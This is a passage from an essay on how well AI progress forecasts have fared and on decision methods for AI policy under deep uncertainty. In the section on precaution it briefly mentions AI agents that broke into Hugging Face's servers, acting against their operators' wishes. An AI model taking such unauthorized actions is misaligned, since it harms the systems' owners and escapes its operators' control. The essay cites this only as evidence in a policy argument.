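The small change between 2016 and 2022 understates how much more optimistic researchers became about AI progress. Without new evidence, a forecaster who expects the same chance of success every year should move the date one year later for each year that passes. A median 45 years away in 2016 would still have been 45 years away in 2022, in 2067. The researchers answered 2060, seven years earlier.

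Part of the 13-year jump in 2023 may be due to a change in who answered. That survey had about four times as many participants as the previous one and recruited from six publication venues instead of two. The phrasing of a question can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, but both surveys asked the same question, so phrasing cannot explain the jump.

A fourth survey, in December 2024, produced the largest miss. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

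If the chance of success is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of success within the first 21 months, so the result was unlikely under that forecast but not impossible. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and he calls his own estimate "woefully off".

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in LEAP, a project that asks experts about AI every month and also surveys superforecasters and the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own stated uncertainty. A government that consults only one expert therefore misses much of the uncertainty, even if that expert is candid. Most of the forecasts were also far less dramatic than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

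On mathematics, the panel did better than the 2024 survey but still expected much slower progress than occurred. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The survey closed in mid-September 2025, a year before OpenAI's announcement. These forecasts receive Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, but they should count as one test because one event settled all three.

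The panel's spring 2026 survey shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Participants predicted the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

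The panel's view of AI's impact by 2040 has changed less. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. These small changes may be reasonable, since a surprise on software tasks is only indirect evidence about whether AI will matter as much as agriculture.

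The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If AGI does arrive by 2100, the median expert's date is 2050. A headline of "AGI by 2050" would overstate this forecast, because someone with these views would give AGI by 2050 a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

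Another LEAP result caused a dispute over a similar distinction. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute first presented this as a probability, but changed the wording after critics, including titotal, objected. The share differs from a probability because an expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the scenario thinks there is no chance that a majority will.

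### Todd's scorecard and a better year

In October 2026 Todd compared LEAP forecasts, including his own, with results so far. The table combines some of those forecasts with forecasts for 2025 from a separate survey, which Epoch AI assesses in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
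| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
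| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low, and most panelists' were even lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that three quarters of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or less on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. AI had almost reached 60% by the end of 2025.

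Todd attributes his errors to expecting progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace and to misreading small gains on a hard test. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After a year it is 8%, and after another 18 months it is 64%. Someone who assumed the score would keep rising by six percentage points a year would expect 17%.

Participants in the separate survey forecast FrontierMath much more accurately. They answered around the start of 2025 and predicted the year-end score almost exactly. Todd made his forecast in August, with months of extra evidence, and still expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI reached by the end of 2025. So at least some people could have forecast that year's progress with the information available at the time.

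Todd's scorecard is a small sample, and he graded it himself. He counts three results within his stated ranges and two misses, both of them forecasts of slower progress than occurred. He calls his formal forecasts "rushed", and reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected the two assumptions at the end of 2025.

### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the boldest forecasts and has also been one of the more accurate. It described month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

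Two of them have since graded the scenario by its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated 70–90%. If the scenario puts an event *m* months after April 2025 and reality moves at pace *s*, the event should arrive after *m*/*s* months:

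| Pace | Full automation of coding (January 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |

Even at the slowest pace in the table, superintelligence would arrive before 2030, much sooner than most experts expect AGI. But the calculation assumes that the pace will stay constant and that the later steps are possible. Early in 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would push the slowest path's arrival date back to mid-2030.

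A single percentage also hides errors in both directions. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in annual revenue for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the company reached about $20 billion. It predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Progress on time horizons was 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the graders used the trajectory their model implied or the mistaken curve they had published. This choice matters more because the forecasters were grading their own work.

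METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

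The figure of 1.7 is close to the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times. A figure near the bottom of that range would be much less surprising, so the new evidence is important but imprecise.

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers was late 2029. It had moved to mid-2028 by April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and to November 2027 by August. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, and he gave a 90% chance of such an AI arriving by October 2070. In November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's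 human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known forecasts instead expected too much progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions by September 2026, and four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce. The correct prediction was that AI would win Olympiad gold, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

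A list of the loudest predictions is bound to include many extreme ones, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. Some of the misses were also mistakes of timing. Lazar noted in 2026 that Anthropic's engineers barely write code themselves, so Amodei's forecast came true late, at least inside his own company. Todd estimates that readers would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, although this adjustment would not have made Hinton's forecast correct.

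Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect from AI on GDP or employment by now. This was a fairly easy forecast because large economies rarely change quickly, and it resembles the no-change rule that individual tournament participants failed to beat. Its success does not show that the effects will stay small. Sarma and colleagues cite Danish data that showed minimal effects of AI on the labor market through early 2024, but a weak technology and a powerful one in its early years would both produce that result.

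An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, scientific publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. People have also underestimated AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI help, so they don't simply underestimate technology and overestimate its social effects.

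High test scores have also been a poor guide to useful work. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 4% to 20% faster, but METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to work without it.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at first, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is less than half the 94% that AI had scored on FrontierMath two months earlier. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work that November, none met the standard for employees on any task. AI does worse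 on paid work than on tests, but a forecaster who had treated the 2.5% as a lasting limit would have made another large mistake.

### Miscalibrated or unknowable

Results on AI capabilities have mostly come in above forecasters' medians. If progress were merely hard to predict, well-calibrated forecasters would give wide ranges, and results would fall above and below their medians about equally often. Errors in one direction suggest that forecasters are making a consistent mistake, which they can learn to correct, so frequent surprises don't prove that nobody can forecast AI.

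The accurate forecasts support this reading. Simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as the tournament's participants, the survey median for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right, and Todd improved by giving more weight to the recent trend. None of these forecasters had to know which discovery would raise the scores, so their success is compatible with Popper's argument.

Correcting the mistake is harder than noticing it. If events that a group gives a 10% chance happen 40% of the time, someone could read the group's "10%" as 40%, but estimating that 40% requires many independent events. The tournament had only four AI outcomes, and they largely shared a cause. The correction might also fail on the next question. Raising every forecast for 2025 would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse, because the survey median was 88% and the result was 81%. Expecting faster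 progress on hydrogen would also have made a bad forecast worse.

Forecasters can also run out of time to learn from their errors. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were already among those who expected the fastest progress, but a few months of 2026 still surprised them. Last year's correction may be too small if AI continues to speed up its own development, or too large if chips or electricity run short.

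The record suggests that forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead have missed because forecasters were miscalibrated, not because the scores were unknowable. We can't conclude the same about forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because there is no outcome yet to correct them against. The median date in surveys has moved earlier, but that shows only that researchers' estimates have changed.

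### Whether the skill carries over

People who foresaw fast AI progress have gained credibility, but being right about speed does not settle whether AI will be dangerous, since a fast-developing technology can be either safe or dangerous. Amodei's expectations of rapid progress have held up better than most experts' did, though some of his dates were too early. He has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, while experts in a 2026 survey cited by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050.

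The tournament found no link between accuracy and beliefs about risk. Similarly, Epoch AI found that people who expected advanced AI soon were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it much later. Both groups could predict the next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about whether continued gains would lead to AGI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that keep short-term scoring while looking for ways to weigh long-term claims against each other.

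One question that divides the camps will be settled soon. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Suppose a typical LEAP expert gives it 2%. If it arrives by then, the result will favor a forecaster who said 50% over that expert by 25 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favor the expert by only about 2 to 1 (0.98 / 0.50). Its arrival would therefore be strong evidence about whom to believe on timing, but its absence would leave much of the disagreement in place.

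Forecasters who are right about AI's technical progress can still be wrong about political outcomes. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters with good records earned them mainly on technical questions. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into reasoning models and then agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological camps, and AI that changed people's political views. The surge was smaller than he feared, the internet did not split, and he now says he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. *AI 2027* also had China centralizing its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

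Two scenarios with the same lead author cannot establish a general rule. The political predictions that failed were also predictions of dramatic change within a few years, and predicting no change would have been more accurate than most of them. Kokotajlo also got some social outcomes right, correctly predicting that AI companies would earn enough to pay for $100 million training runs and would control what chatbots say about their feelings.

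A more useful distinction may be between outcomes that many people produce and decisions that a few people make. Benchmark scores and revenue depend on the work of thousands of people, so a single choice usually matters little and a trend can continue. Whether China merges its laboratories depends on a handful of officials. Extrapolating trends also can't answer some of the questions on Nardo's own list of important open questions, such as who most influences Donald Trump's views on AI and whether the United States and China will negotiate.

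Nardo also considers it a bad sign that *AI 2027* was less precise than the 2021 scenario, even though a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a single detailed story can seem precise by leaving out the author's uncertainty, while later events can test whether a range of dates was well calibrated. A more serious limitation is that the team's dates assume development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast includes no estimate of how likely governments are to intervene.

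The best evidence on long-range political forecasting comes from outside AI. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. Accuracy also declined faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage at shorter range.

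This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, because it suggests that a short-range advantage can last if the subject stays the same. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI. Their results also give no reason to expect skill to carry over from one subject to another. Knowing about nuclear proliferation did not make anyone better at predicting borders, so being good at predicting FrontierMath scores may not help someone predict what Congress will do.

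The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. Agreement among them would not show that they are right about those topics. LEAP now also includes questions about security and geopolitics, and as those resolve, the institute can check whether the panelists who were most accurate about benchmarks were also accurate in these areas.

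## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

We won't know for years whether skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to politics or catastrophe, because the questions that could show this will take that long to resolve. Governments will make many decisions about AI before then. A minister who distrusts every available probability still has to choose, even if the choice is to do nothing. Risk analysts, philosophers and defense planners have worked on this problem for decades. Some of their methods describe the evidence more fully instead of giving a single probability, and others change the rule for choosing.

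### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that people who ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe mix up three questions. He separates them using the six-sided die mentioned earlier, which has three known faces, one with a star and two blank.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One face in six certainly has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6.
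- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. Two faces certainly have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- The observer can estimate the probability from the faces already seen. One of those three has a star, which gives 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden faces. If the observer looks at them and finds all three blank, then belief, plausibility and probability all become 1/6.

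The mathematician Glenn Shafer set out the theory behind these measures in 1976. The theory suits evidence that bears on a question only indirectly. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. A jury can have 80% belief in his guilt but has no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

Lohn records an expert's view of AI risk as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*. To get a probability, he leaves ignorance out:

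*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons.

| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and attributes the remaining uncertainty to chance. More research would not change this expert's 25% estimate, so a policymaker who trusts it should choose protection suited to a one-in-four risk. The second expert has almost no evidence either way and bases the 25% on 0.4% of what there is to know. Research looks much more worthwhile in this case, because a modest discovery could move the estimate to 2% or 80%. A survey that collects only probabilities would record the two experts as agreeing.

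A single probability might also exaggerate disagreement. The skeptical group's estimate was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, but both could hold the same belief in catastrophe. Suppose each view is written as [belief in catastrophe, belief against it, uncertainty]. With the uncertainty left out, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1% and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. The groups would then differ only over the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked them for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments suggest that their beliefs in catastrophe differ too.

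The match at 25% depends on Lohn's formula. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which leaves the first expert at 25% but moves the second to 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Lohn is right that a single probability leaves out a lot, but how to convert his triplets into a probability is a matter of convention.

Combining the judgments of experts who disagree is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and both assign the rest of their certainty to no catastrophe. Their agreement that catastrophe will happen has weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement that it won't has weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the other weights to sum to 1, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042. Under Yager's rule,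 the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance.

| What the other 85% and 80% represent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

So the same two experts can support a belief of 3% or 32%, depending on the analyst's choices. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging. In the case of full certainty, it would give about 17%. Logarithmic pooling seems the better default for AI risk, because most of the experts have been reading one another's work for years.

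Lohn concedes that some combinations produce paradoxes, including a kind that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will stagnate and 1% certain of catastrophe, while another is 99% certain that it will bring prosperity and 1% certain of catastrophe. Catastrophe is the only outcome both consider possible, so an analyst using Dempster's rule would conclude that it is certain. Using Yager's rule, the analyst would assign one in ten thousand of the belief to catastrophe and the rest to ignorance.

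The experts also still have to invent the numbers, and they have had less practice with belief than with probability. Their answers are hard to score, since someone who answers [0, 0, 1] to every question will never be wrong. Lohn says his main aim is clearer communication. He asks policymakers to keep requesting probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it, which is useful even if nobody does the arithmetic.

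A belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% describe an expert's ignorance well, but a minister given these answers may still be unable to decide whether to restrict AI.

### Three rules for one decision

Suppose a government is choosing between light rules, preparation (independent testing, trained staff and emergency plans) and a strict limit on how capable AI systems may become. AI might stall, advance safely, or become dangerous. The table shows an invented score for each policy in each of these futures, where higher is better. Regret is how far a policy's score falls below the best score in the same future.

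| Policy | AI stalls | AI advances safely | AI becomes dangerous | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Preparation | 50 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Strict limit | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A minister who maximizes expected value needs probabilities. If the minister assigns 40% to a stall, 40% to safe progress and 20% to danger, light rules score 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 64. Preparation scores 58 and the strict limit scores 40, so the minister chooses light rules.

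The other two rules don't use probabilities. Someone who follows maximin chooses the strict limit, because its worst score is higher than that of any other policy. Someone who follows minimax regret chooses preparation, because its largest regret is the smallest. Three careful people who each follow a different rule can therefore choose three different policies from the same table.

Choosing by expected value requires less precise probabilities than it seems to. If a stall and safe progress stay equally likely, light rules come out ahead whenever the chance of danger is below one third. Skeptics who put it at 0.1% and worriers who put it at 25% would therefore choose the same policy. But the threshold depends heavily on how bad the disaster is. If light rules scored −1,000 in the dangerous future instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1.4%, and the two groups would choose different policies.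 People who follow maximin or minimax regret would make the same choices as before.

Both rules have odd consequences. Maximin considers only each option's worst case, so a minister using it would still choose the strict limit even if preparation scored a million in each of the first two futures and 39 in the third. Under minimax regret, adding an option that the minister rejects can change the choice among the others. For example, a subsidy for AI companies that scores 20, 150 and −50 would be rejected because its largest regret is 90. But its score of 150 would raise the regret of the other options in the future where AI advances safely, to 50 for light rules and 70 for preparation. The minister would then switch from preparation to light rules, though it is hard to see why a rejected subsidy should have that effect.

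### Plans that work in many futures

In robust decision-making, analysts stress-test each proposed strategy over a great many plausible futures and look for the conditions that make it fail. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper developed the method at RAND in the early 1990s while working on climate change and on Eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. According to Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, the method uses computation to improve decisions rather than predictions.

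*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how the procedure applies to flood walls. Analysts compare several walls across the plausible futures, using measures such as regret or the chance of flooding. The weaknesses they find suggest walls that nobody had considered, and sometimes a better list of futures. They repeat the analysis until they understand the trade-offs.

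Designing new options may be the most valuable part of the analysis. Suppose analysts notice that preparation scores only 30 in the dangerous future, so they add a legal power to halt AI training quickly. The new package scores 48, 78 and 55. It beats the strict limit in every future, so the minister can drop the strict limit without knowing any probabilities. Maximin and minimax regret had pointed to different options, but the new package is best under both. A real halt might not work as well as these invented scores assume.

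*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends "robust satisficing", in which a decisionmaker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In the original table, the strict limit is the only option that reaches 40 in every future, but it never reaches 50. The choice therefore depends largely on the standard the minister sets.

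Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robustness is plausible only because people are implicitly relying on probabilities, and why anyone should settle for good enough when they could optimize for robustness. The first question is serious for AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. If 900 of 1,000 scenarios are variations on a cyberattack, an analyst who counts successes has in effect given cyberattacks a 90% probability. Any new weights the analyst chose would also work like probabilities. The analyst can avoid this problem by looking for the conditions under which a policy fails, because a failure is informative however many of the scenarios show it.

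Scenario planning is similar to this approach but less mathematical. Planners describe a few very different futures and ask how an organization would cope with each. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts this way and to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for. American defense planners, for example, prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The RAND review adds that planning for the harder cases often produces tools that also help in the easier ones.

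One argument for planning for early AGI is that the harm could be severe if AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared. If it comes in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing capacity and technical staff it can use anyway. An argument against is that early regulation can favor large companies over start-ups and block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

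Sarma and colleagues respond by favoring measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as government expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. This is sensible, but these are the easier choices. People argue about policies such as a strict limit on AI development, which would be very valuable in some futures and very harmful in others. Some of the useful measures also take years to build, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many would not be ready on the shortest timelines.

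### When a mere possibility counts

Planners who ask for "plausible" scenarios need a way to exclude the rest, since almost anything could happen. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) studied what he called mere possibility arguments, which move straight from "this could happen" to "so we should stop" or "so we must go ahead". His subject was nanotechnology, where critics warned of mind control, enthusiasts promised cheap solar power, and each side noticed the uncertainty in the other's predictions.

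An argument from a mere possibility can be sound. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head for fun, and is about to pull the trigger when someone says that it could be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no evidence that it is loaded. Someone else might want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to diseased organs, because the devices could turn out to be poisonous years later. This argument is much less persuasive, because the same devices could cure diseases that existing treatments can't.

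Hansson proposed two tests. In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite outcome of the same act that is at least as plausible and important. If there is one, the original argument fails. For example, if someone argues that governments should stop AI because it could help terrorists design a virus, one could reply that it could also help doctors design a vaccine. Hansson pointed out that such a possibility cancels the argument for stopping but doesn't show that anyone should go ahead.

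The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Critics said nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but the same is true of almost any useful invention. The promise of cheap desalination was also no reason to fund nanotechnology in particular, since biotechnology might have been as likely to provide it.

The first test is harder to apply to human extinction. AI could cause it, but could also prevent it, perhaps by stopping a pandemic. If both claims are only possibilities, they cancel out and neither supports a policy. That changes once someone has specific evidence for one of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers are some evidence that AI systems can act against their operators' wishes, although a break-in is very far from extinction. The pandemic argument also needs an account of how AI would stop one,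 and what would be lost if that help came five years later. The test can show which claim still lacks evidence, but it doesn't settle the question.

The pistol also differs from AI in that putting it down does almost no harm. If a precaution does harm *c* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *c*/*L*. For the pistol, *c* is close to zero, so almost any probability is enough. A halt to AI research would have a large *c*, including the harm from any medical treatments it delayed, so the mere possibility of a loss is not enough to justify it.

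Official versions of the precautionary principle are narrower than "better safe than sorry". *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two well-known formulations. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread conference statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

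The second version is harder to defend for AI, because nobody can prove that a new model will never do serious harm. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, argues that such one-sided burdens of proof lead to extreme conclusions and that weighing expected values works better. He adds that expected value also justifies great caution about novel and transformative technologies.

The case for precaution is strongest when there is specific evidence of a danger, the damage would be hard to undo, and people can lift the measure if the danger turns out to be small. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to postpone two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. Seven months later, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards, and the work resumed. The case is weaker when the precaution could itself lead to many deaths. If AI might cause a disaster but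 might also prevent thousands of deaths a month, the principle of avoiding grave harm supports both delaying AI and developing it.

### Cluelessness about the far future

Hansson's first test relies on opposite possibilities cancelling out when nobody can tell which is more plausible. Philosophers have argued for years over whether the same reasoning can save ethical claims about the distant future. In 2000 James Lenman argued that people are almost entirely clueless about the total consequences of what they do. He took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make an act right or wrong. In the 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the problem is not limited to consequentialism.

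Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and when they conceive their children. Different children are born, and everything they do follows from that help. The number of people affected grows with each generation, so the effects don't fade. They also don't neatly cancel out in practice. If the help is worth 1 unit and leads to 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the later effects will typically add up to about 80 units in one direction or the other. The help then has only about a 50.4% chance of leaving the world better off.

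Greaves accepts this but denies that it matters for decisions. The later effects are as likely to be good as bad, so on average they add nothing and the expected value of helping is still 1. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does.

Lenman anticipated this reasoning and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. Someone who knows only that a book is a single color could give "red" a probability of 1/2, because the book is either red or not, or 1/10, because red is one of ten colors on a list. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false, but she still thinks it works when two stories are exact counterparts, and she notes that medical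 statistics depend on similar assumptions. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman's paper of the same title, argues that no such principle is needed, because ignorance is not a reason against saving a child. Greaves has a stronger case than Lenman, since few people would let a child drown because the rescue might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century.

Greaves is much more troubled by a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness. Charities that hand out bed nets prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this does good and that it does harm. Outside funding for health care might also make governments less inclined to provide it. These effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and because the arguments about them are not symmetrical, there is no reason to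 expect the effects to cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Efforts to influence AI seem to fall into the complex category. Funding safety research might prevent a disaster, or it might make companies confident enough to release more powerful systems sooner. Each claim has its own mechanism and evidence, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other over a thousand years.

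Ethical claims are therefore less secure the more they depend on the far future. We don't need a view about the year 3000 to judge that companies should stop their agents from breaking into other people's servers. But the claim that we should slow AI down because this will make the next million years better depends on the effects that are hardest to estimate. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that many priorities proposed by effective altruists are in tension with reasonable assumptions about acting under such uncertainty. He concludes that no compelling decision theory both supports a focus on the long term and takes the depth of the uncertainty seriously.

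Anyone who defends preventing extinction by appeal to the far future must argue that our descendants' lives would be good on the whole. Preventing extinction may look like an exception because extinction would clearly leave no descendants, but that alone doesn't show that their lives would be good. Objecting to the deaths of people already alive doesn't require this argument.

*Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey, 2012) replies that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than skepticism about the external world troubles people who believe that world exists. This defends consequentialism as an account of what makes acts right, but gives little help to someone deciding which charity or AI policy to support.

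Greaves raises a more practical doubt about her own argument. Choosing a career, having children and raising taxes to pay for schools also involve good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make these decisions without paralysis. Perhaps they should feel more clueless than they do, or perhaps donors and AI strategists should feel less so, but both groups still have to choose when the reasons don't settle the matter.

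### Whether every choice implies a probability

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, object that people who refuse to give a probability still reveal one through their choices. In the version of the table where light rules score −1,000 if AI becomes dangerous, a minister who chooses preparation over light rules is acting as if the chance of danger were above 1.4%. Bayesians argue that it would be more honest to state the probability and let others criticize it. On this view, a rational person who is clueless still settles on some probabilities, however tentatively, and acts on them.

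The objection is partly right. If the minister is trying to maximize expected value, her choice commits her to a probability above 1.4%, but that could be 2% or 60%. An observer would need to see many more of her choices to narrow the range, and those choices might not fit any single probability.

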